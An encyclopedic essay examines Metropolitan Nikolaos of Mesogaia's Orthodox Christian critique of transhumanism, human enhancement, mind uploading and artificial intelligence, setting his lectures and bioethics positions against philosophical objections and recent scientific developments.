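# Metropolitan Nikolaos of Mesogaia's critique of transhumanism and technological enhancement

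## Who Metropolitan Nikolaos is and what he is arguing against

Metropolitan Nikolaos (Hatzinikolaou) of Mesogaia and Lavreotiki is a bishop of the Orthodox Church of Greece who trained as a biomedical scientist and writes on bioethics. In lectures and articles since 2016, he has argued against transhumanism, the movement to use technology to raise human physical and mental capacities far beyond their present limits. He thinks the movement tries to replace human beings when it should heal them. He contrasts it with theosis, or deification, the Orthodox teaching that a human being can enter into union with God, as a gift of grace, while remaining human. Orthodox Christians regard this union as the purpose for which God made people.

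As metropolitan, Nikolaos is the bishop who heads the diocese of Mesogaia in Attica, outside Athens. He holds two doctorates, one in biomedical technology from Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one in bioethics from the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki. Both are listed in the author's note to Chatzinikolaou (2024), *Artificial Technology (ChatGPT)*, an article in the journal *Theologia*, which spells his surname that way in English. He has chaired the Bioethics Committee of the Church of Greece's Holy Synod, so his work has included advising other bishops on medical technology. His training gives him some authority on prostheses, implants and genetic techniques but less on machine learning or the philosophy of mind, and he has been fairly open about this limit.

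### The texts

His earliest text on the subject is "Transhumanism versus Theosis: Two Approaches to Transcendence", a lecture he gave on 19 November 2016 at a symposium in St Nicholas Cathedral, Seoul. The Orthodox Metropolis of Korea announced the symposium as *Orthodox Christianity & Contemporary Problems* (2016). The organisers wanted Orthodox scholars to explain how technology challenges and conflicts with life and faith. The other speakers discussed addiction to technology in Korean society, personhood, and Descartes's project of mastering nature and death. According to Project SOW's report, *International Symposium Orthodox Christianity & Contemporary Problems*, the audience included scientists from several disciplines and ordinary citizens.

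Three years later, on 10 October 2019, he addressed a very different audience on artificial intelligence: the Hierarchy, the assembly of all the diocesan bishops of the Church of Greece. The published text is Nikolaos (2019), *ΤΕΧΝΗΤΗ ΝΟΗΜΟΣΥΝΗ* ("Artificial Intelligence"), subtitled "How intelligent and how wise?" The idea for the address came from a discussion in the Standing Synod, the smaller body that governs the Church between assemblies, whose members saw how much the subject occupied the young. Most of the address is a briefing that runs from the ENIAC computer of 1946 through smartphones, game-playing programs and self-driving cars to the European Union's ethics guidelines of 2019. Human enhancement and the copying of minds into computers get little more than a page. The argument about human nature comes at the end, under headings such as "Challenging God and self-deification".

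Chatzinikolaou reused that ending, almost word for word, in the *Theologia* article of 2024. The new material is about ChatGPT. He prints a conversation from 16 September 2023 in which he asked the chatbot about its bioethical and theological implications. He also had it compose a hymn to St Nicholas, and noted that it called the saint "almighty", a title that belongs to God alone. The chatbot wished him luck at a conference, so the article probably began as a talk. The conference may have been the centenary conference that *Theologia* held in October 2023, for which the Church of Greece (2023) published a programme, but the only evidence for this is that the dates match.

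The overlap shows that Nikolaos had formed his central argument by 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it does not depend on anything chatbots have done since. He left the page on enhancement techniques and uploading out of the 2024 article, so the Greek address is still the best source for what he means by those terms.

He returned to Seoul on 27 September 2024 as keynote speaker at a second symposium, "AI from a Christian Point of View: Servant or Overlord?" A Catholic priest and a Protestant pastor also spoke at the joint Orthodox, Catholic and Protestant event. In October 2025 he addressed the Hierarchy again.

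### The lecture that Bigorski Monastery published

Another text is important because transhumanism is its main subject rather than the final topic in a discussion of AI. Bigorski, an Orthodox monastery in North Macedonia, published a lecture on its website in at least four parts. The first part, *Transhumanism and Deification*, is dated 2 January 2021, and the fourth is dated 8 February. The pages for the first two parts give no author, but a tag page on the same site has the name Metropolitan Nikolaj of Mesogaia, in Macedonian, beside the third part.

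This is probably the Seoul lecture of 2016. The speaker says that his title contains two terms, transhumanism and deification, and that it suggests a comparison between them. He also objects that the word "transcendence" does not always suit deification. This objection is slightly odd in the Bigorski Monastery version, whose title does not contain the word, but the Seoul title does. The speaker expects his listeners to find deification strange, which fits a mixed Korean audience much better than a Greek congregation, and he mentions his own background in science and technology.

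The wording also supports the attribution to Nikolaos. In the second part, the speaker blames the progress of science and the wide range of technological applications for people's confidence that they can do without God. Nikolaos uses nearly the same pair of phrases in the 2019 address and follows the same reasoning: people feel all-powerful, so they neither need God nor want him. His authorship looks secure, but without a statement from the monastery or the symposium's organisers that the two texts are one, that identification remains only probable. Single words in the English text are weak evidence, because the monastery revised its English pages in October 2024 and the text may have been translated through Macedonian.

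### What he says he does not know

Metropolitan Nikolaos begins his discussion of transhumanism by saying that the concept is unfamiliar to him and that, despite his scientific background, "I do not fully grasp the essence of transhumanism". In the Bigorski Monastery text, he adds that he would rather listen and learn than speak at length. This is partly rhetorical, as he contrasts his unfamiliarity with transhumanism with his listeners' unfamiliarity with deification, then moves quickly to deification, the subject he knows. But the admission also describes the lecture accurately, because he asks what transhumanism is for without working through the answers its defenders have given.

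He was equally modest in 2019, when he asked the bishops to forgive his boldness in accepting the task, since he was no specialist in artificial intelligence and the subject was too deep for him. He said a sound judgement needs both an exact understanding of the technology and a deep knowledge of theology. He would deal mainly with the technology, in a talk that was informative and descriptive, "not so much theological". Near the end he repeated that he had deliberately avoided a theological approach, and he recommended two theological studies by other clergy, which he had received in the previous two days.

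The disclaimer holds for about four-fifths of the address, but in the rest he makes strong theological claims. He sees "arrogant atheism" behind the new techniques and contrasts the image of God with the self-deified man. He republished these pages in a theological journal in 2024 without apologizing again for being a non-specialist, although he warned there that a final theological position would be "rather precarious" while the technology moves so fast. A reader can reasonably treat his technical descriptions as those of a well-informed outsider and judge the concluding argument by the same standard as any other argument.

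### Transhumanism in its own words and in his

The British biologist Julian Huxley seems to have coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Alfsvåg (2015) explains that Huxley, much like the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, had in mind a further stage of evolution. Present-day transhumanists are more interested in using technology to bring the change about themselves. The nearest thing they have to a creed is the 2009 version of the World Transhumanist Association's Transhumanist Declaration. It expresses the hope of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and humanity's confinement to Earth. It calls for individuals to have wide personal choice over techniques that assist memory, life-extension therapies and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. It also acknowledges that the misuse of new technologies could do grave damage.

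Nikolaos works from more general sources. In the lecture he takes his definition of transhumanism from Wikipedia, which fairly describes it as a movement to transform the human condition by developing technologies that greatly enhance human capacities and making them widely available. Neither the 2019 address nor the 2024 article cites a transhumanist writing about transhumanism. The closest is a 2024 footnote to a paper on language models in academic writing, co-written by Julian Savulescu, a philosopher well known for defending enhancement. Nikolaos cites it for the danger of forged research. He is arguing against a broad ambition that he sees in modern culture, and he does not ask whether any particular transhumanist holds it in the form he attacks. That is understandable for a bishop speaking to bishops, but it means that engagement with the movement's better arguments has to come from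 elsewhere.

His definition of human enhancement needs some care. The term usually means changing the body or brain to strengthen its capacities, as opposed to curing disease. ISCAST, an Australian Christian organisation concerned with science and faith, follows that usage in its discussion paper on transhumanism: ISCAST (2025) treats restorative technologies separately from enhancement, and leaves the speculative ones for another chapter. In 2019 Nikolaos drew no such line. He defined enhancement as a natural, artificial or technological alteration of the human body that strengthens its physical or mental capacities. He then gave examples:

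- the selection of embryos before implantation, and the production of eggs and sperm in the laboratory;
- plastic surgery, orthodontics, prosthetic limbs, pacemakers, artificial organs, doping and dietary supplements;
- drugs that stimulate the brain, and also the internet and mobile phones.

Nikolaos's definition puts the pacemaker and the memory implant under the same term, although a pacemaker restores a heartbeat and he does not suggest that its wearer is becoming a new species. Transhumanists like to press this point, arguing that medicine has always improved on nature and that there is no reason to stop at the next device. If Nikolaos wants to say that healing is good and redesign is not, he needs a distinction that his own list blurs.

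Metropolitan Nikolaos objects to projects that would make people no longer human or no longer mortal. More modest interventions can be set aside here, because a patient who receives a new hip, or a treatment for heart disease that adds ten healthy years, remains both.

The post-human is the being that would succeed present humans after radical enhancement. In the definition that Alfsvåg quotes, its intellect would be as far above any living genius as humans are above the other primates. Transhumanists generally reserve "transhuman" for someone partway there. Nikolaos uses the Greek word *metaanthropos* (literally "after-human"), which he explains as the human who comes after *homo sapiens*. The English version of the 2024 article usually translates it as "transhuman", which may mislead readers who know the movement's vocabulary.

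A second difficulty is that Nikolaos uses the word in more than one sense. At one point in the 2019 address the *metaanthropos* is a human being whom technology has altered, but later it is a robot, or a virtual likeness that people construct and then admire. This wide usage has a precedent in *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, allowed that a post-human might be a wholly artificial intelligence. But it seems clear that an objection to building a humanoid machine is not by itself an objection to strengthening someone's memory, so readers often need to check which sense Nikolaos means.

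Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. In Bostrom's account, a machine would scan the connections between a person's brain cells, and a computer would then carry out the same computations as that brain. The uploaded person would go on living in the computer, would not age, and could keep back-up copies in case of accident.

Nikolaos described a different procedure to the bishops, which he calls *apofortisi*, the "unloading" of the brain. A detailed scan transfers or copies conscious thought into a digital system, which processes and strengthens it, and the result then goes back into the biological brain. Because the person never leaves the body, uploading in this sense is an extreme form of cognitive enhancement. It raises a worry about freedom, whether someone whose thoughts have gone through such a process still governs them.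 The transhumanist version raises a worry about identity, whether the mind in the machine would be the same person or only a copy. Nikolaos grants that the procedure is fantasy for now, but he is troubled that it already shapes what people desire and hope for.

That hope is clearest in technological immortality, which means escaping death by technical means, such as halting ageing or moving the mind to a machine. The online magazine Seen & Unseen distinguishes a biological route, in which people keep their present bodies and treat them with drugs and gene technology, from a post-biological one. The intermediate goal is a drastically longer life in good health, and the final goal is to overcome death. These goals are quite different, because a person who lives to 150 in good health still dies, and a Christian could welcome the extra years without giving up any beliefs about death. Nikolaos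 asks in the lecture whether transhumanism can abolish death, but he does not discuss the techniques or their chances of success. He moves immediately to whether it could cure people of destroying themselves.

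## From genetic engineering to human enhancement

Nikolaos came to human enhancement through medical ethics. He founded and directs the Hellenic Centre for Biomedical Ethics in Athens, and two of his earlier books, *Free from the Genome* (2002) and *Members of One Another* (2005, on transplants), address issues that doctors and patients already faced. His views on particular treatments are clearest in his lectures and articles, where he accepts much of modern medicine, some of it warmly.

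### Transplants

Nikolaos has few reservations about organ transplantation, even though it is invasive. At a meeting of transplant surgeons in Thessaloniki in 2022, he said that he loves organ donation very much. In another lecture, he said his first reason for speaking was a sense of responsibility towards people whose only hope of living is an organ. The Bioethics Committee of the Church of Greece took a similar position in its principles of December 1999, stating that the Church wants to help the recipient and owes respect to the donor.

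The theological reason came out most clearly in December 2015, when Nikolaos addressed a symposium in Thessaloniki. The Church normally leaves a dead body alone, he said, because doctors can tell when the body dies but not when the soul leaves it. It makes an exception for donation, where someone consents out of love to give life to others. He also ranked the family's consent above the individual's own wish, provided the family respects that wish, because he sees the family's consent as a relationship and the wish as only a right. (The proviso does not settle what happens when a family refuses an organ that the dead person wanted to give.)

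For Nikolaos, a transplant is good because of the way one person gives and another receives. The foreign heart itself does not trouble him, and he nowhere suggests that it makes the recipient less human. Giving and receiving are of limited use as a test for enhancement, though, because a memory implant has no donor.

### Assisted reproduction and embryo selection

He is much more guarded about reproduction. He set out the Greek Orthodox position in English in the journal *Reproductive BioMedicine Online*, under the spelling Hatzinikolaou (2008). The article opens much like the Bioethics Committee's Greek text of January 2006, so it probably gives the committee's view as well as his own.

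Nikolaos begins his argument with the embryo. He holds that its cells are human, that it can develop only into a human being, and that its soul comes into being together with its body. He concludes that it has the same human identity as an adult from conception, and therefore a right to life. For this reason he rejects the phrase "surplus embryos" and opposes freezing embryos, experimenting on them or destroying them. In 2015 he argued more cautiously that nobody knows when or how the soul is present, and that people should respect embryos from the start because they may contain a human being. The cautious version is harder to refute, since a critic has to say how much risk of killing a person is acceptable.

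Within these limits, Hatzinikolaou accepts some fertility treatment as a matter of dispensation, the Orthodox practice of relaxing a strict rule out of pastoral care. A couple may use insemination with the husband's sperm, or in vitro fertilisation (IVF) if doctors use only the couple's own eggs and sperm and create only as many embryos as they will implant. He considers this medicine because he regards the couple as suffering from a common illness, though he would rather they adopted. He refuses donor eggs and sperm because they bring a third person into the marriage, and he has similar objections to surrogacy. He calls reproductive cloning more an insult than an achievement.

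The question of enhancement first arises with embryo testing, in which doctors examine embryos made by IVF before deciding which to transfer to the womb. Nikolaos grants that testing for a therapeutic or preventive purpose fits the classic idea of medicine. But he says that in practice doctors seldom treat an affected embryo. They choose not to transfer it, so the therapy "appears to be the destruction of the unhealthy embryo". He expects the same tests to lead to choices of sex, hair colour or eye colour, and to what he calls a eugenic perception of life. He also fears that fertilisation outside the body will allow genetic interventions that nobody can control and that could alter the species.

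His objection to discarding embryos depends on their moral status, and it applies equally whether parents want to avoid a fatal disease or to have a child with blue eyes. It would hold just as strongly even if no one pursued enhancement. The worry about hair and eye colour is a prediction about where the practice will lead, and someone who thinks an early embryo is not yet a person could share it.

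### From correcting nature to enhancing it

In the 2015 address, Nikolaos most clearly stated the distinction he needs. He complained of a wish to alter human physiology (how a healthy body works) "with corrective arrogance" instead of treating human pathology (what has gone wrong with it). He added a footnote to this sentence about a company that had just announced that it wanted to move a person's consciousness into an artificial body after death. He was therefore already thinking of the transhumanist project as an extreme case of a problem in medicine almost a year before the Seoul lecture.

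In the same address Nikolaos wrote that technology had entered our bodies, where it replaces organs, corrects genes, modifies functions and regulates behaviour, and that it does not intervene only to heal. In 2019 he repeated the passage to the bishops in a somewhat longer form. His additions included a reference to enhancement, in a phrase about technology multiplying human capacities, but he dropped the remark about healing and with it the contrast with therapy.

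In that address he defines enhancement as any alteration of the body that strengthens its capacities, and this definition has the same gap. His examples fall into three groups: embryo selection, in which he includes a fertility technique called cytoplasmic transfer; devices and procedures for the body; and action on the brain.

He then names several recent techniques that he thinks raise questions about the future of human identity. In cytoplasmic transfer, an embryologist injects some of the material around the nucleus of a donor's egg into the egg of a woman whose embryos have failed to develop. In mitochondrial replacement, the embryologist moves the nuclear DNA from an egg with faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, into a donor's egg with healthy ones, so that the child does not inherit the mother's disease. CRISPR-Cas9 uses a guide molecule to lead an enzyme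 to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell's repair of the cut disables or rewrites a gene. *Genetically Engineered Salvation?* (Christodoulakis, 2024) describes the aim of such editing as the deliberate modification of an organism's structure or functions, which is broad enough to include both curing a disease and redesigning a healthy body.

Cytoplasmic transfer is meant to overcome infertility, and mitochondrial replacement to prevent disease. Nikolaos's objection to both is consistent, because both need a donor's egg. He could also point out that the child may inherit a little DNA from a third person, and that a daughter may pass it on. But even by his own definition, this inherited change is not an enhancement, because it does not add to anyone's capacities, such as strength or intelligence.

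### The germ cell and the brain

Nikolaos told the bishops that two places had until then been closed to technology: the germ cell, from which eggs and sperm come, and the brain. The law forbade intervention in either whenever people proposed it. He chose these two because he thinks the brain, thought and speech, feelings, self-determination and genetic identity separate humans from other animals. Earlier machines and medicines improved strength, speed and lifespan, which he does not think set humans apart, but a technology that enters the germ cell or the brain affects what makes someone human.

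This is about half right as legal history. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which Greece ratified, forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. No comparable legal barrier protected the brain, and doctors were intervening in it long before transhumanists took an interest. Surgeons performed tens of thousands of lobotomies in the middle of the twentieth century, for the most part legally. Doctors later learned to treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy with deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes. According to vatopedi.gr's *Bioethics Conference of the Council of European Churches (CEC)* (2012), a neurologist told a church conference in Brussels in 2012 that some of these patients also gained in memory or mood, and that researchers had therefore begun to consider the method for enhancement.

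In the 2024 English article, Chatzinikolaou writes that the law forbade such interventions "because of the risks involved", a reason he does not give in the Greek address. If anything, this weakens his case, because a ban based on risk loses its purpose once a procedure becomes safe, whereas his real objection would apply even to a perfectly safe one.

Nikolaos calls intervention in the brain the most revolutionary and critical of the techniques he lists. He mentions neural implants and links between brains and computers, with the "unloading" of the brain as the next step. He does not explain the ranking, but the reason seems to be freedom, since in 2008 he had called free will God's greatest gift to man. Changing the brain might affect the person who does the choosing, whereas a changed gene affects the body and temperament that person has to live with. Anestis Keselopoulos, a theologian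 from Thessaloniki, similarly argued in the paper he sent to the Brussels conference that improving mental traits is especially problematic because it interferes with free will.

The worry is serious, but it does not apply to every brain intervention. A drug that lifts a severe depression usually gives the patient more choices, and so does an electrode that steadies a tremor. The mobile phone, the most ordinary item on Nikolaos's list, may be a better example for him. Chatzinikolaou observes that ordinary use of a mobile phone already creates complete dependence, and a phone that its owner cannot put down probably harms self-determination more than most implants do.

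### "Not cures"

Nikolaos connects his bioethics to his attack on transhumanism near the end of the 2019 address, in a criticism he repeated in 2024. He lists corrective genetic interventions, techniques for changing sex, the enhancement of nerve cells and genetic identity, and artificial intelligence, then writes, "All of these are not cures; they are improvements, corrections, modifications, post-creative techniques." He believes they come from a wish to correct the Creator, and he bases his charge of self-deification on this.

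The four items do not belong together. Enhancing a healthy person's nerve cells is not a cure, and neither is AI, but only because building a computer program alters nobody's body. Doctors who offer sex reassignment regard it as treatment for a diagnosed condition, so Nikolaos would have to argue that they are wrong about the condition or the remedy. Including corrective genetic intervention weakens his case most, because it can clearly be medicine. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had treated a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disease by correcting the faulty gene in his liver cells.

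Another Orthodox bioethicist, Koios, makes a more careful distinction. According to the theologian Niki Nikolaou, he holds that only interventions meant to improve physical, mental or moral traits are wrongly called therapy, and that the Church should take a different position on them than on other genetic interventions.

Many philosophers doubt that even this narrower distinction holds. Bioethicists often discuss two boys who will both be 1.60 metres tall as adults. One lacks growth hormone because of a tumour, and the other has short parents. Both face the same disadvantages, and the same injections would help both, yet a doctor who treats only disease must turn the healthy boy away. Vaccination is also hard to classify. It gives healthy people a defence they would otherwise gain only by catching the disease, yet people generally count it as medicine. Critics conclude that whether a change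 counts as therapy is morally irrelevant, and that the right question is whether it does the person good at an acceptable risk. Nikolaos's own list supports their view, since he counts pacemakers and prosthetic limbs as enhancements without condemning either.

His best reply is the distinction he drew in 2015. Healing restores or protects the working of a human body, so pacemakers and vaccines count as healing, whatever list they appear on, but doping does not. Orthodontics counts if the patient has trouble chewing, but not if the patient merely dislikes a crooked smile. Some cases are unclear, but setting a broken arm is still clearly different from adding a third arm. To make this distinction work, he needs an account of disease. The Church of Greece's delegate at the Brussels conference (not Nikolaos) said that disease had to be defined first, and recommended St Basil the Great, who considered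 medicine a gift of God as long as people do not make an idol of it.

This answers the charge that no line exists, but it does not explain why the healthy short boy should go without his injections. Nikolaos could explain that better by appealing to motive, as he does when he writes that the problem with building an intelligent artificial man is "why and how" people want to do it. Stavros Balogiannis, an Orthodox neurologist at the same conference, proposed a test of this kind. He could accept enhancement if it did not hinder a person's relationship with God or promote vanity, and if it served God's glory and the good of humanity. A test of motive seems to me the most defensible form of Nikolaos's position, but he would then have to take genetic correction off his list, or object to it only where it destroys embryos, because parents who want to spare a child a fatal disease are not being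 arrogant.

Orthodox belief does not by itself lead a person to reject human enhancement. Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Russian Orthodox thinker of the nineteenth century, wanted to give humans wings and remove their digestive tract, as Eugene Clay recounts in a chapter of Tirosh-Samuelson and Mossman (2011), *Building Better Humans?*. Clay grants that Fedorov was not typical.

### The Lekkas proposal and the techniques of today

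A footnote to the 2019 address describes a far stricter policy. While the European Commission was discussing its ethics code for AI, Fr Georgios Lekkas, an adviser at the Church of Greece's office to the European Union, submitted a paper on AI ethics. As Nikolaos summarises it, Lekkas rejected the individualist view of the human being and proposed a "social principle" that AI systems should always and only serve people's need for deep coexistence within the one body of humanity. He concluded that any attempt to cross human capacities with machines is a crime against humanity and should carry the heaviest penalties in European law. He also wanted laws against AI systems that imitate people so closely that others can hardly tell the difference or come to believe humans and machines are equals.

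Nikolaos calls the paper noteworthy but does not say that he supports each demand. Lekkas's criminal clause would be hard to reconcile with the rest of Nikolaos's bioethics. In September 2025 Neuralink said that twelve people had received its brain implant, which lets people with paralysis control a computer by thought. Taken literally, the clause would criminalize the surgeons who implanted the devices, and possibly anyone who fits a robotic arm.

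Heritable gene editing is much further from ordinary medicine. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first children from edited embryos in November 2018. Nikolaos spoke to the bishops less than a year later, but his address does not mention him. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Mitochondrial replacement has gone ahead under regulation in Britain, where doctors in Newcastle reported in July 2025 that eight children had been born through it. Their parents wanted them to escape a serious inherited disease, but Nikolaos's rule against donor eggs would still have forbidden the procedure.

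## His arguments against the post-human, mind uploading and technological immortality

Nobody has yet built a post-human or uploaded a mind, so Nikolaos bases his arguments against both on what people are like now and on what he thinks a machine can never be. He seldom sets these arguments out step by step, and several are questions he leaves his listeners to answer. Anyone who wants to test the arguments has to supply the missing steps first.

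### Hunger before post-humans

In the lecture that Bigorski Monastery published, he asks how transhumanism could solve poverty or war. He says the United Nations had recently reported that people waste $570 billion worth of food every year, which could feed 200 million people. He argues that ending hunger is already possible and takes no originality, special knowledge or superhuman ability. People who have the means to end hunger and do not use them lack goodness. Enhancement would only give them more means, so it would leave them as hungry, warlike and addicted as before. He says, "What we need is wisdom, not intelligence; virtue, not strength; love, not technology."

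The food example is weaker than it looks. The United Nations counted about 795 million undernourished people in 2015, so by his own figures the wasted food would have fed roughly a quarter of them. In poor countries, farmers lose much of their crop before it reaches a shop because they lack cold stores, dry silos or good roads. Better crop varieties and artificial fertiliser did much to reduce hunger in the twentieth century, and both took special knowledge. His list of unsolved problems also includes natural disasters and mental illness, which are not failures of virtue.

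Addiction and war are better examples for his argument. Most heavy drinkers know that drinking harms them, and a more intelligent government could use its intelligence to plan a war as easily as to avoid one.

Nikolaos also questions transhumanism's priorities. He asks what the point is of creating post-humans while people still struggle to survive, or of building a computer that beats the world chess champion while everyday problems remain. This assumes that research and relief compete for the same effort, which they mostly do not. Closing a laboratory would not move its budget to famine relief. A Christian critic might add that in John's Gospel it is Judas who complains that the money for a jar of perfume should have gone to the poor. Chess is also a poor example. Google DeepMind built a champion program for the board game Go and later built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins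 and is now an everyday tool in medical research. At a book launch in Athens on 8 October 2025, Nikolaos himself pointed out that four of the five people who won the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry were AI specialists.

Some defenders of enhancement accept his diagnosis but draw the opposite conclusion. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human morality evolved in small groups and is inadequate for dealing with nuclear weapons or climate change. They want researchers to look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. If such a treatment worked, enhancement would supply the virtue that Nikolaos finds missing.

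He could reply that no known drug reliably makes people more just or more loving, and that cruel people would be the least likely to take one. He would probably add that love produced by a drug is not the person's own, since he thinks virtue has to come from free choices. This argument is convincing about love, but less so about a drug that calms a violent temper and leaves the person to decide what to do.

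### The maker and the successor

Nikolaos then asks in the lecture whether transhumanism could cure human self-destructiveness by creating a successor, an artificial intelligence able to foresee and prevent every form of self-destruction. If a post-human could manage this, he asks, why could its human creator not do the same? With the missing step added, the argument is:

1. A post-human could prevent human self-destruction.
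2. Human beings would make the post-human.
3. Makers can do whatever the things they make can do.
4. Human beings could therefore prevent their own self-destruction, and do not need a post-human.

The third step is false. People build cranes that lift loads they could not lift themselves. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess, though they could not have beaten him. Nikolaos mentions the chess computer a paragraph later.

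By October 2025 he believed the reverse. In the Athens talk he warned that people cannot defeat an intelligence that can draw on the computing power of every device on the internet. He cited Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, on the danger that a superintelligence would treat humans as humans have treated less intelligent species.

He may have meant a better argument in the lecture. People often destroy themselves by failing to do what they could do, and a cleverer adviser does not change that. If the successor only gave advice, people could ignore it as they ignore their doctors. If it forced them to obey, it would restrain them without curing them. This version avoids the false step about makers, but it overlooks an option between advice and force. People often ask others to restrain them, as a drinker does by handing over the car keys before a party, and a machine could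 help in the same way without ruling anyone.

### Uploading and self-determination

In 2019, Nikolaos described a kind of uploading in which a computer strengthens a scanned copy of a person's thought and returns it to the brain. He expected this to raise the person's higher mental powers to an unimaginable degree. He also said that it would "naturally" abolish every trace of self-determination (*autexousion*, the Greek theological term for the freedom to choose) and subject the person to a mechanism of deterministic control.

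He does not explain why this is natural. He seems to assume that each state of a digital system fully determines the next, and that nothing such a system produces can be free. On that assumption, a person who took back the processed copy would have replaced their own thinking with the output of a set of rules.

A programmer could build randomness into the system, but a random choice is no freer than a fixed one. The greater difficulty for Nikolaos is that the biological brain may be as deterministic as a computer if its cells also obey physical laws. His argument would then imply that nobody is free, uploaded or not. Compatibilist philosophers hold that people act freely when they act on their own reasons and nobody compels them, even if earlier events determined those reasons. On their view, a faithful copy of a brain would be as free as the original.

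Nikolaos could not accept this, because he regards free will as a gift from God. But if freedom belongs to the soul, a brain scan would not capture it, and it is hard to see why returning improved memories or skills should destroy it. Learning a language also changes the brain without taking away anyone's freedom. In *Personhood and artificial intelligence*, Doxastakis takes the Orthodox position that only human persons have moral self-determination. That would explain why the computer in the middle of the procedure is not free, but the patient is a human person both before and after the procedure.

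A more convincing reason to fear the procedure is that whoever writes the software that processes the copy could change the patient's tastes, loyalties or beliefs before returning it. The patient would wake up agreeing with the changes. This fear of control by other people makes sense whether or not brains and computers are deterministic, so even a compatibilist should share it.

### Copies, and how far off they are

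Transhumanists who hope to live on in a computer face a different problem. Suppose a scan leaves a woman's brain unharmed, and a program with all her memories starts running on a server. She and the program then have separate experiences, and she does not die if somebody deletes it, so the program seems to be a copy of her. It would have been exactly the same program if the scan had destroyed her brain, and it is hard to see how her death could have made it her.

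One transhumanist reply proposes replacing the brain's cells with electronic parts one at a time, so that there is no moment when one person stops and another begins. Another comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being the same person matters less than people think, and that what matters is whether someone in the future has the right connections to one's memories and character. Philosophers have not settled the question.

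Nikolaos does not raise the objection that an upload is only a copy, and his own version of uploading mostly avoids it, because the patient's brain stays where it is. Yet the objection would serve him better than the argument about freedom, because a copy would save nobody from death. It also suits a tradition that takes the body seriously. Kornarakis, in *Artificial intelligence and the contemporary human being*, discusses the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system, and asks what happens to intimacy and self-awareness when communication has no body.

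Nikolaos's own argument against technological immortality is that the post-human is "material and perishable". He is right that servers burn, companies fail and back-up copies only improve the odds of survival. Most transhumanists would agree, since they want a life with no fixed limit rather than one that cannot end. His argument therefore counts mainly against the word "immortality".

In 2019 he called uploading a fantasy for the time being, and it still is. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a millionth of the volume of a human brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a computer model based on the fly's wiring to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself.

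The nerve cells in that model are highly simplified, and a wiring diagram records where cells meet but not everything about how they affect one another. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells. Researchers also make these diagrams from thin slices of dead tissue, so nothing could be transferred back into the scanned brain. Nobody knows how to carry out the last stage of the procedure Nikolaos describes.

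He gave the bishops no evidence for his claim that uploading already dominates what people desire. A few people have acted on the hope, but by 2018 only 25 had paid a $10,000 deposit to Nectome, a company that planned to preserve brains so that someone might later recover the minds.

### Machine minds

In 2019 Nikolaos distinguished intelligence from consciousness. He told the bishops that humans have both, but that decades of enormous progress in computer intelligence had brought no progress towards consciousness. He said the world might therefore end up with superintelligence that is aware of nothing. He cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari for this.

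In 2024 Chatzinikolaou went further and wrote that human consciousness is non-algorithmic (it does not work by following fixed rules) and that no conventional digital computer can model it. He cites *The Emperor's New Mind* by the physicist Roger Penrose.

Penrose bases his argument on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic (beyond a very basic level), there is a statement that cannot be proved using the rules, although a mathematician who trusts them can see that it is true. Penrose concludes that mathematicians understand more than can be proved using any set of rules. He thinks understanding requires consciousness, so he concludes that consciousness cannot be a matter of following rules either.

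The standard objection is that the mathematician has to know that the rules never lead to a contradiction. If a mathematician's mind runs on an enormous algorithm, nobody could write it out, let alone check it for contradictions, and the mistakes that mathematicians make suggest that it might contain some. Mathematicians would then be as unable as a machine to recognise the statement that their own rules cannot prove. Most logicians and philosophers who have studied Penrose's argument reject it for this or a related reason.

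Nikolaos also uses Penrose's book rather oddly. His footnote cites the second chapter, which explains what algorithms are, but the argument from Gödel comes two chapters later. Penrose also attributes consciousness to physical processes that no ordinary computer can imitate, rather than to a soul. This leaves open the possibility of a conscious machine of another kind.

Chatzinikolaou also writes that the chatbot "fails to innovate", although it constantly renews itself. Chatzinikolaou (2024) is blunter in the Greek original, *Τεχνητὴ Νοημοσύνη (ChatGPT)*, where he writes that it is unable to be original. He is not consistent about this, since in the same article he credits such programs with original images and says they can write an original scientific paper.

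He has also moved away from his other claims about what machines cannot do. In 2019 he told the bishops that computers had not yet mastered translation or musical composition, and that AI meant clever machines but not thinking ones. In 2024 he listed musical pieces among the things AI produces. In his 2025 Athens talk he repeated his 2024 list of AI's advantages, but he changed "rapid and flexible thinking" to rapid and flexible *creative* thinking, left out the remark about originality and spoke of "thinking machines".

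Programs had produced original work before his article appeared. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. DeepMind's FunSearch is a closer comparison because, like ChatGPT, it uses a language model. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) described how the model wrote short programs, an automatic evaluator scored them, and the best went back to the model for improvement. One problem they tackled was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points. The largest previously known had 496, so the model could not have copied its answer.

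Nikolaos could repeat his remark that the chatbot's knowledge is vast but not deep. FunSearch partly supports this, since it tried an enormous number of programs and discarded most of them. But a discovery can be original even if its author does not understand it.

A result like this does not strictly refute Penrose. His argument concerns truths that a given set of rules cannot establish, and a search that scores one program after another does not need to find such truths. But Penrose chose mathematics as his example of what a conscious mind can do and an algorithm cannot, and that example looks less convincing once algorithms can make mathematical discoveries.

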